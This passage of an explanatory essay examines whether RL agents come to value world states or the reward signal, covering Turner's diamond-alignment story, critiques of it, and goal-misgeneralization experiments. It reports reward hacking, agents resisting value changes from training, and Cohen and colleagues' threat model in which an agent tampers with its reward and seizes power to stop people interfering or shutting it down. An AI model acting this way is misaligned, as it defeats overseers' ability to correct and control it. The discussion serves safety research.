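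The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that a wrong ranking exists somewhere, but not that the agent will act on one. A model that contains errors isn't exploitable if it still ranks every policy correctly. If it is exploitable, the two policies it misranks might differ only slightly in value, or the agent might never consider choosing between them.

To deal with small differences, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if reality and the model each favour a different policy by more than ε. It then derives how far ahead an agent can safely plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as

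1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½·[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. On the right, δ is the model's worst error across all states and actions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (a completely wrong one). Setting ε to 1, the most reward the agent can earn in one step, simplifies the right side to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Largest safe model error δ, with ε = 1 |
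| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0001 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 0.000009 |

Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The last row uses DreamerV3's discount factor, but many of Dreamer's tasks have continuous states and partial observations, which the theorem does not cover. A tolerance of one step's reward is also strict when the total reward can reach 333. Allowing reversals of up to a tenth of that total raises the safe error to about 0.0003. These are worst-case guarantees, so an agent with a less accurate model may still do well.

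In the card example, the relevant error is the worst-case error. A model can be almost perfect on average and still be badly wrong about what happens when a card covers the camera, because the agent has rarely or never seen it happen. If training contained few separating cases, it did little to test the model's predictions about them.

The paper also proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong model, some other reward function would cause the same reversal in an agent with a correct model. An experimenter who watches the agent hold up the card therefore can't tell from that choice whether it values the camera's number or mistakenly expects the card to change the box. If the experimenter can read the model's prediction for the box, a prediction of 0.3 would rule out the mistake.

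## The argument that a concept learned by prediction captures the reward

Hibbard's design and the agents that use a current reward function both need a person to specify which part of the agent's world model matters. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, argues that ordinary training could tie an agent's choices to that part without anyone specifying it. If a network already has a concept of the thing its designers want when the first rewards arrive, he expects the rewards to tie its choices to that concept.

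### What reward does to a network

Turner's premise comes from his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. The definition therefore relies on a separating case, in which the agent can have only one of the two. He doubts that training usually produces reward optimisers.

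His reason is the way reward enters the training. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, the update after an action is

Δθ = α·(R − b)·∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, α is the learning rate, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. R is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, often the return the agent usually gets. R and b determine only how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network needs no concept of reward for this update, and it doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, although UNREAL, for example, does.

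In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. The resulting update strengthens what the network was computing at the time, such as recognising trash and moving the arm. The network wasn't computing anything about the button, so the update can't strengthen a computation about it. If the agent later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it want to do so more and clear away less trash, which is a bad plan by its current values. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he revised this in November 2022 because reward can also create new ones, as when someone learns not to buy pizza on a full stomach.

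Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. This is a reply to the common objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The box and the camera are tied in the same way. To break the tie, Turner relies on what the network already represents when it is rewarded.

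In September 2023 Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, so it doesn't cover world-model agents such as Dreamer. A critic pointed out that this restriction may not be enough, because a network trained by a model-free method can learn to plan, and might plan for reward. Turner added in 2025 that he had overlooked language models, which may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

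### From a concept of diamonds to a value

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner invents a detailed history of an AI that learns to value diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and the only test is whether the AI ends up making a lot of them. (It also kills everyone, which counts as a success in this exercise.) Turner expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't claim that advanced AI will be built this way. The history has five stages:

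1. **Prediction.** A large network learns to predict several kinds of data, with more diamonds in them than usual. It then learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point, Turner expects it to have a concept of diamonds close to the human one.
2. **First rewards.** The network controls a robot, which earns reward for approaching a diamond it can see. Since the network already represents the diamond, a small change is enough to link that concept to the action of approaching.
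3. **Look-alikes.** The trainers put other objects in the diamond's place and penalise the robot for approaching them.
4. **Harder tasks.** The agent plays simulated chess, solves mazes and so on. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward, and the network keeps learning to predict throughout.
5. **Self-knowledge.** The agent learns how training changes its values and avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds.

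Turner uses "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations, and he wants the diamond shard to become the strongest. The first stage relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is organised. If it is right, the designers only have to attach reward to the network's existing concept of a diamond, without defining one themselves, and the agent will then seek out typical diamonds.

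The look-alikes in the third stage include a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object and a small object. Each excludes a simpler rule, such as approaching gems or anything shiny, that would otherwise earn the same reward. Turner suggests inspecting the network's features and choosing objects until only the diamond feature predicts when approaching is rewarded. He also relays a suggestion to put a written label under the diamond, so that the network's concept of diamonds is more active when the reward comes. Hermann and colleagues' results on availability support this idea.

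This has to happen early, before the network knows it is being trained. Turner argues that until then, it can't behave well just to protect some other value from training. Its choices therefore show what it really responds to, and the updates change that directly.

He then expects the link to protect itself by what he calls gradient starvation. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the agent sees a diamond and approaches it with probability

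p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)),

where w is the strength of the link. If it approaches and earns a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0, the update to w is proportional to 1 − p. An equally active feature that feeds the same decision gets an update of the same size. When w is 0, this factor is 0.5. When w is 5, the agent approaches 99.3% of the time and the factor is about 0.0067. A rival concept that first appears at this point therefore gets about one seventy-fifth of the push that the diamond concept got at the start. In the two-feature example, likewise, the signal would gain no weight if its feature appeared only after the state feature had fitted the reward.

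As the network keeps learning to predict, it may form concepts that describe the world better than "diamond" does. Turner expects the diamond concept to survive because the agent's decisions already depend on it and those decisions keep earning reward.

He lists five open questions. The first is whether this general picture of how values form is correct. The second and third are how designers can make sure that the diamond concept forms and that the diamond shard forms from it. The fourth is how they can make sure that this shard generalises and connects to the agent's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it. The fifth is what happens to the agent's values when its view of itself changes. For example, a robot that wants to be near diamonds might discover that it is a program running across a server farm, and it would no longer be obvious what counts as near.

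### When the trainer makes mistakes

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, accepted most of the steps in his comments on Turner's post, but thought the argument was fatally flawed because it assumes that the trainers label every object correctly. If they sometimes reward the agent for approaching a fake diamond, the rule "approach what the trainers will label a diamond" predicts the reward correctly in cases where "approach diamonds" does not. Once the network represents the labelling process, training will strengthen the rule about labels more than the rule about diamonds.

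Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the earlier essay, replied that learners find it very hard to infer the distant causes of their data. People have to read neuroscience to discover their brain's reward circuitry, since noticing when they feel rewarded doesn't reveal it. Even neuroscientists don't usually spend their lives trying to activate that circuitry. Pope added that networks often memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding the more complex rule that explains them.

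Wentworth partly agreed, but said the agent didn't need to understand the whole labelling process, because people's mistakes follow simple patterns. He mentioned a simulated robot hand whose trainers judged it from video. It learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. The network would have needed only a concept of how things look, which it could easily learn through prediction.

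Turner thought the timing favoured his view. He imagined between 50 and 1,000 labelled trials at the start of reinforcement learning. The network would already have the concept of diamonds, but it would never have seen anyone watching it and handing out rewards. He asked why an update would build a new concept of labelling when it could use the existing diamond concept.

Wentworth answered that both rules have to be built from the network's existing concepts, so the comparison should be between the lengths of the two descriptions. "Diamond" may be a single concept, but "approach a diamond" also needs a concept of approaching and some idea of the agent's own position. A regular mistake might have a description that is no longer. "Things that look like diamonds", for example, is a useful concept in its own right, because real diamonds and good fakes are both used in jewellery. (Turner did not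 think that approaching a diamond required a concept of the self.)

They also disagreed about how much a few mistakes would matter. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits of reward information it predicts correctly. Turner guessed that the effect would be roughly proportional to the error rate. Suppose the diamond rule begins with 1,000 times the weight of the rule that includes the mistakes, and each mistake doubles the second rule's relative weight. Ten mistakes would make the weights about equal, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and this would take about 1,000 trials if the trainers are wrong once in every hundred. If the effect is proportional instead, the same error rate might give the second rule only about 1% of the influence. Neither had measurements to settle this, and Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth.

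Some mistakes in giving rewards are much more harmful than others. Turner's examples were missed rewards. For instance, rewarding cut gems 99% of the time and uncut gems 90% of the time might only make the agent prefer cut gems. Wentworth was more worried about rewards for the wrong thing, such as a convincing fake. Turner replied that one such reward would strengthen a preference for look-alikes a little, but that most rewards in his curriculum would not involve that preference.

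The calculation above gives Wentworth's worry some support, because starvation protects the diamond link only while that link predicts the reward. Suppose the agent can recognise a fake that its trainers can't, and approaches it only 5% of the time. When it does, it earns a reward and the update factor is 0.95, about 140 times as large as for a familiar diamond. Averaged over all encounters, including those where the agent stays away, the update from a fake is still about seven times as large. The diamond concept is inactive, so the update strengthens whatever else is active, perhaps a concept of what the trainers will accept.

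If the network can't distinguish the fake from a real diamond either, the fake activates its diamond concept, and the reward doesn't train it to separate the two. Better prediction can therefore create the conflict, because the network starts to detect mistakes that its trainers miss.

Pope expected the agent to end up with many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Turner thought this would make the agent's values more robust, since some of the shards would probably be close to what the designers wanted. Wentworth replied that the different ideas would probably fail in the same situations. Having many ideas doesn't help if a good fake diamond fits most of them.

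### Whether the value survives reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a criticism of the proposal soon after it appeared, arguing that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds produces a robot that approaches diamonds, not an intelligent agent. He added that if the designers include tasks that require thought, the rewards will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his curriculum already included such tasks. He agreed that the agent would acquire other values, and in his own story it also ends up valuing power, games, human approval and reward.

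Soares also expected the agent to learn values close to the intended one, such as liking glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why the agent would learn these instead of the diamond value, rather than in addition to it. He agreed that the diamond value might not form properly and called this one of the main ways the story could go wrong. But he thought fairly simple changes to training could fix it.

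They disagreed most sharply about what happens when an intelligent agent examines its own values and tries to make them consistent. Soares pointed out that reflection doesn't always favor the strongest impulse. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and may later decide that the unease was right. He saw no argument that an agent with many values would settle on diamonds, and he expected the best outcome by its mixed standards to contain a lot of something other than diamond.

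Turner replied that an agent choosing its future values would judge the choice by its current values. If it makes most of its decisions based on how many diamonds they produce, it will reject a plan that leads to a future without diamonds. This is close to Everitt and Hutter's argument for scoring future states with the current reward function.

The reply works only if the diamond shard is already dominant and its concept can distinguish diamonds from imitations in the agent's predictions. If the concept is active for a convincing imitation, the agent will approve of a future full of imitations, judging by its present values. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives the agent separate values for acquiring, producing, being near and seeing diamonds, and a good picture of a diamond might satisfy the value for seeing them. Turner expects acquiring diamonds to dominate, partly because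 the trainers reward the agent for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over two certain ones and penalize the opposite choice. Wentworth doubted that this training would teach the agent to make diamonds at all, because it rewards being near existing ones. He suggested rewarding any increase in the total amount of diamond instead, and Turner agreed that designers could add this to the curriculum.

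Soares's last objection was that the original diamond problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for diamonds, in the hope of learning how to aim any intelligent system at a target. Turner had never claimed to solve that problem. He thinks it was the wrong problem to choose, because an agent that optimises a single quantity would be extremely hard to get.

### Which steps present-day networks could test

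The stages of Turner's argument make different demands on training, and most of them don't need a very capable agent to test.

| Claim | Does the concept have to come first? | Does the reward have to be accurate? | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction creates the concept | Yes, before any reward | No | Check whether a probe can tell diamonds from unfamiliar look-alikes |
| Reward links action to the concept | Yes | Mostly, without simple patterns of mistakes | Change the diamond feature, hold the others fixed, and measure how often the agent approaches |
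| Look-alikes remove rival rules | Probably; otherwise a new rule may be easier to learn | Yes, on the look-alikes especially | Offer objects that fit the rival rules but never appeared in training |
| The link starves later rivals | Yes, and the link must be strong before a rival appears | Yes, since mistakes leave rivals something to explain | Introduce a rival concept early or late, and compare its influence |
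| The agent protects its values | Yes, and the value must already dominate | Until the protection begins | Hard to test without an agent that understands its own training |

The order of learning matters in nearly every row. But Warstadt and colleagues' results on grammatical rules suggest that learning the concept first isn't enough. A network might have learned the concept of a diamond before its first reward and still learn to approach shiny things. The look-alikes would correct this mistake, as examples that separated the two features did in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. But the look-alikes can't separate "diamond" from "what the trainer takes for a diamond", because the trainer decides the reward on every trial.

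Another commenter on Turner's post questioned whether order would matter in very large networks. Each update changes a large network only slightly, so it may behave more like an ideal Bayesian learner, which strengthens every hypothesis that fits the evidence, regardless of which came first. Order would then have little effect, although the commenter noted that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect. Turner replied that the agent's earlier behaviour affects which rewards it later encounters. Order therefore matters even if the network is a good Bayesian, since an agent that never approaches fakes won't find out that its trainers reward them.

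If order does matter, experiments on small networks may still be informative about larger ones. Turner cites a study in which networks with different designs learned to classify real images in a similar order. Stronger networks first learned the same examples as weaker ones, then learned more. The researchers could break this pattern with artificial data, so it seems to depend on the data as well as the networks. The study was about classification, and an agent's values might develop differently.

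Accurate reward may not be enough either. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post that Turner co-wrote, reports an experiment on reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The experimenters asked a language model for solutions under instructions that encouraged hacking, discarded the hacks, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions without the instructions. The model hacked more often after this training. The reasoning that came with the solutions may explain this. In the team's later analysis, half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training therefore strengthened reasoning about how results would be judged, as well as rewarding correct results.

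This supports Turner's premise that training strengthens the computations behind an action. It is also a problem for the diamond story, because a trainer who checks only whether the robot approached a diamond can't tell which computation led it there. Two robots could earn identical rewards while one acts on its concept of a diamond and the other on its concept of what the trainer wants to see.

### Prediction also teaches the agent about its training

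In Turner's story, the network keeps learning to predict. It eventually learns how its own values influence its decisions and how rewards change those values, because this helps it predict what it will observe and do next. It has then learned about reward through prediction, just as it learned the diamond concept, and reward can compete with diamonds as something the agent values. Turner accepts that updates can then attach to reward, and expects the agent to develop a weak value for it.

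The comments on his post describe two possible outcomes. In one, the agent learns how the trainers make mistakes, exploits them, and earns rewards that strengthen a value for whatever the trainers will approve. In the other, the agent already wants to keep its diamond value when it learns about the mistakes, and it avoids exploiting them because it knows how the rewards would change it. One commenter thought the agent would notice the mistakes before it could protect its values this way, which is an advanced skill. Another expected the agent to understand changes in its own values first, because people write a lot about addiction but the network has little information about how its trainers label things. Turner added that starvation might protect the diamond value without this skill.

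An agent that knows about the danger might still give in. One comment compares this to a person who knows that a web page will change their habits for the worse and sometimes opens it anyway. The agent would also have to recognise harmful rewards before it received many of them, but Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to deliberately test what its reward depends on.

Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a related danger for a future agent that learns both a model of the world and an estimate of how rewarding each plan would be. As learning continues, the agent's motivations fit the reward function more and more closely, until they include the function's errors. If human approval earns reward, for example, the agent may learn to force people to approve. Byrnes's agent is model-based, so Turner's restricted premise doesn't directly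 apply to it, but the same pressure exists in the diamond story as long as the trainers keep giving rewards and making mistakes.

Designers could try to avoid this by ending the rewards once the diamond link has formed and letting the agent continue with prediction alone, so that it receives no mistaken rewards. But Turner relies on rewards from harder tasks to make the agent capable, and on continued reward to keep the diamond concept in use. Without continued reward, prediction would still change the features the link depends on, and nothing in the training would keep the link attached to diamonds.

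## The reward signal is also part of the world

The main objection to the proposal is that better prediction also makes the proximal reading easier to learn. An agent that learns to predict a room also learns to predict the camera in it, so the training that gives it a feature for the number on the box can also give it one for the number the camera records.

Cohen's chess program defaults to the distal reading of its reward because its world model doesn't include computers. Adding a prediction objective that covers computers would remove some of this protection against the proximal reading.

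### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will end up with the proximal reading. Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains individually on the podcast Hear This Idea.

The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points.

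The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so accounts for the value of gathering information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

The third assumption is that the agent doesn't start out far more confident in the distal reading than in the proximal one. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter write that both should seem plausible to an agent without strong innate convictions about such details. The fourth is that the agent loses little by testing the two readings.

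The card example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent will face the same choice N times and gives the proximal reading a probability q. If it always does the useful work, it expects 0.6 each time. Holding up the card once loses 0.3 if the distal reading is right. If the proximal reading is right, the agent finds this out and gains 0.4 every time. Testing therefore pays if

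q × 0.4N > (1 − q) × 0.3.

| Number of choices N | The test pays if q is above |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000075 |

Cohen's own example of an agent that shouldn't bother with a test is one that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. With the numbers above, an agent with those odds would need to expect about 750 million choices before the test was worthwhile. (The calculation leaves out the risk that someone sees the card and switches the agent off.)

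When the agent runs the test, it receives the number on the card as its reward. All its past rewards still match the number the camera saw, but they no longer all match the number on the box. The test always gives this result, because the box affects the reward only through the camera.

An agent might dismiss one strange reward as noise. Suppose each reading gives a 99% chance that the reward equals the number it predicts, and at most a 1% chance that it equals any other given number. Each time the predictions differ and the reward matches the proximal one, the odds in favour of the proximal reading are multiplied by at least 99. If the agent starts out favouring the distal reading by a thousand to one, two such results are enough to make it favour the proximal reading. If it starts at a billion to one, five are enough. A strong prior therefore protects the distal reading mainly by making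 the test seem pointless, and it gives little protection once the agent has seen a few results.

After the card test, the number the camera sees and the number sent along the wire still fit the data equally well, and the agent could test those too. Cohen's interviewers asked whether the agent would then just change the reward in its own memory. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and shut it down. To keep its reward high for a long time, the agent would also have to stop anyone from interfering.

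The last two assumptions are about whether the agent could take control of its reward. The fifth is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to do this permanently, by gaining power over everyone who might interrupt it. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people for all usable energy, since it could always use more to protect its camera. What the agent's values attach to depends on the first four assumptions, not on these two.

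Changing the kind of feedback doesn't necessarily help. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do and infers their goals. Cohen points out that the agent could conclude that people act in order to have human-like actions entered into its machine, although he thinks this proximal reading may be harder to believe.

### A dilemma about the training data

Applied to learned features, Cohen and colleagues' argument creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes that prediction will secure the distal reading. This dilemma comes from analysis, not from an experiment.

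Suppose first that the box and the camera always agree in the data. Let the encoder have a feature

z = j·s + k·c,

where s is the number on the box and c is the number the camera records. Because s and c are always equal, each step of gradient descent on the prediction loss changes j and k by the same amount. The difference between j and k keeps whatever value it had at the start. If both end up at 0.5, the feature predicts both numbers perfectly in training, but when a card with a 1 on it covers a box that shows 0.3, the feature is 0.65. The prediction loss gives the encoder no reason to split this feature into two.

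Now suppose the two numbers sometimes differ and the agent receives reward when they do. Separating them helps the encoder predict, but the reward follows the camera's number. These episodes refute the distal reading for an agent that reasons about hypotheses, and in a network they push the value head towards the signal. Good prediction may speed this up, because a value head that already has a clean feature for the camera's number only needs to give it more weight.

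The agent can learn the difference between the two numbers only from cases where they differ, but rewarding it in those cases teaches it to follow the reward signal.

### Disagreements that carry no reward

The remaining option is to let the numbers differ only when there is no reward. In the first stage, the agent would see covered cameras, misread digits and broken displays, and would learn to predict what happens. In the second stage, it would receive reward, but only when the box and the camera agree.

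The earlier "ignore this one" button is similar, but it signals to the agent that the camera's number is wrong, whereas here the training program leaves reward out. The first stage is therefore useless for an ideal Bayesian with a fixed prior over the two readings, because both readings make the same predictions about episodes without reward and their odds don't change. The method can work only if learning to predict changes which reading is simpler for the learner to express, or which feature gains weight faster. Hermann and colleagues' results on availability suggest that networks can be influenced in this way.

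The method would also need several other things:

- **Another source of information about the box.** If the agent only ever sees the box through the reward camera, a covered box is just a different picture. A second camera would help, or the agent could see the card come down and find that the box still shows 0.3.
- **No reward at all, as opposed to a reward of zero.** If the program records a 0 whenever a card is up, the value head learns that cards are worth 0. That fits neither reading, and the agent may learn to avoid cards without learning to value the box.
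- **A stronger feature for the state than for the signal.** Separate features don't break the tie by themselves. If they have equal scales, the value head in the earlier example relies on the state with a weight of 0.5. This is below the 4/7 needed for the agent to choose the useful work, so it still holds up the card.
- **Continued practice.** In the second stage, the two numbers always agree again, so the rewarded data do nothing to keep their features apart. The agent would need to go on predicting examples from the first stage.

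The third requirement is the hardest to guarantee, but there is some reason for optimism. The state of a warehouse affects what a robot sees in every aisle, while the signal used to report that state may appear on only one screen. If a feature for the state helps with many more predictions than a feature for the signal, training on prediction may make the state feature stronger. A designer could encourage this by choosing prediction targets that depend on the state and not on the signal. But for an agent that works mostly at a computer, the signal might be just as useful for prediction.

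Even if all this succeeds, later exploration can undo it. An agent that tries the card once in every 100,000 episodes will receive about 100 tampered rewards over 10 million episodes. If its reliance on the state is 0.9, it estimates that the card is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and then gets a reward of 1. Because the reward is higher than expected, the agent raises its estimate and becomes more likely to try the card again, so the first few accidents can lead to many more. The unrewarded examples can't correct this, since they contain no information about reward.

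A world model makes the timing harder to control. Cohen discussed this on Hear This Idea when his interviewers pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't pursue that goal directly. He answered that evolution selects only on lives people have lived, and it hasn't had time to adapt them to sperm banks. A training program with a world model can simulate situations that have never happened and train the agent to do well in them.

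The first stage would be enough for the model to simulate holding up a card. As with Dreamer, the reward head then determines whether imagined practice teaches the agent to do the work or to tamper.

### An agent that never tries tampering

One reply to Cohen's argument is that reward can correct an agent only for things the agent experiences. If an agent with the distal reading never runs the test of covering the camera, it receives the same rewards as an agent with the proximal reading, so no amount of training will correct the distal reading.

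Some of Cohen's own designs use this. His pessimistic agent considers many models of the world that fit its past and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. For a plan unlike anything it has seen, at least one of these models will predict a bad result, so the agent avoids the plan. If every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. This agent breaks the second assumption. A short-sighted agent breaks the fourth, because a test uses up a larger share of the time it cares about, as the first row of the table shows.

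Cohen also encourages research on agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions. He praised one such method, RAMBO, which trains the agent's policy to earn as much reward as possible and its world model to predict as little reward as the past data allow. If the record contains no tampering, such an agent can't add any by exploring.

But the box and camera can disagree without any tampering. Sunlight may reflect off the lens, or the digit-recognition program may read a 1 as a 7. If the agent can see what the camera sees, the signal predicts these rewards exactly and the state doesn't. Random errors might not change its behaviour much, because it can't cause them. Errors that depend on its actions are more serious. If a person enters the reward and tends to overrate work that looks tidy, the agent can earn a little more on almost every task by paying attention to the person's judgement.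 It can't do ordinary work without encountering evidence that the reward depends on that judgement.

### An agent that already values the state

Cohen's agent runs the test because it doesn't know its goal. An agent that already values the number on the box doesn't have that uncertainty, and by its own standards the useful work is better than holding up the card. If it understands its training, it also has Hibbard's reason for refusing methamphetamine, because being rewarded for holding up the card would change what it values.

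This is a good reply if the agent has the right values and understands how training affects it. An agent that has the values but not yet the understanding may still try the card by accident. An agent that gives some weight to the signal also has a weaker reason to refuse.

Whether an agent can protect its values by leaving the camera alone depends on the training method. If a reward strengthens the motives that led to an action, an agent that wants to keep its values should avoid tampering. Other methods compare whole policies and keep the ones with the highest total reward. Under such a method, an agent might hold up the card because it values the box, since training would discard a policy that earned less.

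### Whether a network tests hypotheses at all

Cohen's argument is about an agent that compares explanations of its reward, which a neural network might never do. Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* instead treats a model-based agent as two parts. One part plans according to the agent's desires, which attach to concepts in its world model. The other, which Byrnes calls a little demon, edits those desires whenever the actual reward differs from what the agent expected. It doesn't understand the world and follows a simple rule, such as making whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable after an unexpected reward.

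On this picture, the reward signal is one concept among many that can receive credit. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward when all else is equal, from a strong one, wanting nothing else. He expects the weak kind, and mentions three influences on how strong it will be:

1. **Timing.** Credit may go mainly to things that happen slightly before an unexpected reward, which makes the reward signal itself a poor candidate.
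2. **Which concept comes first.** A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and only later learns about the brain signals involved. By then the rewards no longer come as a surprise, so the brain signals get no credit. Turner's gradient starvation works in much the same way.
3. **Simplicity.** The learning process may prefer simple functions of what the senses report over abstract ideas.

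The first two favour the box over the camera, at least if the agent understands the box first. The third favours the camera, because the agent can read the camera's number directly from an image but has to infer the box's number when something is in the way. Byrnes concludes that a robot controlled by a reward button might or might not want to grab the button.

A network can also plan well without aiming at reward. *Reward Function Design* explains that an actor-critic agent generally evaluates complex plans with its learned value function, not the true reward function. But *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, mentions that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of algorithms do optimise for reward.

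Cohen's interviewers put Turner's objection to him, along with the related claim that models don't "get" reward at all. He suggested avoiding the word "reward" and returning to the series of video games. An agent that does well in one new game after another has to observe something, such as the score, that it treats as evidence about its goal. Something physical has to deliver that observation, so the agent can interfere with it, whether or not it is called "reward". A chatbot that learns its task from a user's approval could interfere with what its microphone picks up.

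He also asked whether an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He agrees that it can in a narrow task, and he doesn't object to saying that a chess program just wants to win. In his terms, the program has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. He prefers this wording because it makes clear how strong the bias must be.

Cohen's second assumption implies that an advanced network will do something like hypothesis testing somewhere in its computation. He thinks training will favour this because it improves performance. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a star that was always on the right of the screen, and then the star appears on the left. An agent that is certain it should go right will do worse than one that tries whichever goal seems more likely and changes course if no reward arrives.

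The agent in this example needs to receive reward while it works. If its rewards end after training, it can't check which goal was right, and Cohen says such agents will be of limited use in some contexts. His answer is therefore strongest for agents that have to keep learning new goals from feedback. An agent with one fixed task and no further reward has much less need to model where its reward came from.

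### Treating reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from nearly the same premise as Cohen and reaches the opposite conclusion. The talk is about how reward works in natural minds. It proposes that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", in the way that an image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Reward that an agent manufactures for itself is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a rational agent has no reason to produce it.

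In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ of each step. The agent receives a signal o, with a probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ) that depends on the state, the action, the next state and θ, and uses it to update its beliefs about θ. de Font-Reaulx adds that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also find the right values, without any Bayesian reasoning, if the signal is correct on average:

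E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′).

It fails if the signal misleads systematically, for example if basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

The card breaks this condition. The signal is 1 every time the agent holds up the card, while the basic value is 0.3, so temporal-difference learning will assign the card a value of 1. A Bayesian agent can avoid the mistake, but only if its P(o | s, a, s′, θ) already specifies that a covered camera reveals nothing about basic value. Everitt and Hutter's uninfluenceable reward modelling needs the same information from the designers.

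From prediction, the agent can learn that there is a card in front of the lens and that the box behind it still shows 0.3, but not whether the resulting signal of 1 counts. The agent would receive a 1 if the reward is meant to report the number on the box and the card has corrupted the report, but also if the signal itself is what matters. Cohen's test refutes the simple claim that reward always equals the number on the box, but it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

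## What trained agents do when state and reward come apart

Researchers have trained small agents on tasks where two things always occurred together, then tested them on tasks where they didn't. In most of these experiments the two things were both features of the world, but in a few they were the world state and the reward signal, as in Cohen's example with the card.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set. The agent starts on the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles well but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of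 the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese was always near the upper right corner during training, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's training positions covered quite a large area around it.

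In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers, colour was also easier to recover than shape.

The keys-and-chests task separates a goal from the means of achieving it. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

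None of these tests separates the world state from the reward signal. In CoinRun, the agent receives the reward exactly when it reaches the coin, so it would go to the coin whether it valued the coin itself (the distal reading) or the reward (the proximal reading). An agent that runs past the coin is pursuing neither. Correct rewards can therefore produce a third kind of value, attached to something that accompanied both the coin and the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues list no auxiliary prediction objective in their training setup, so the experiment doesn't show whether prediction would have helped.

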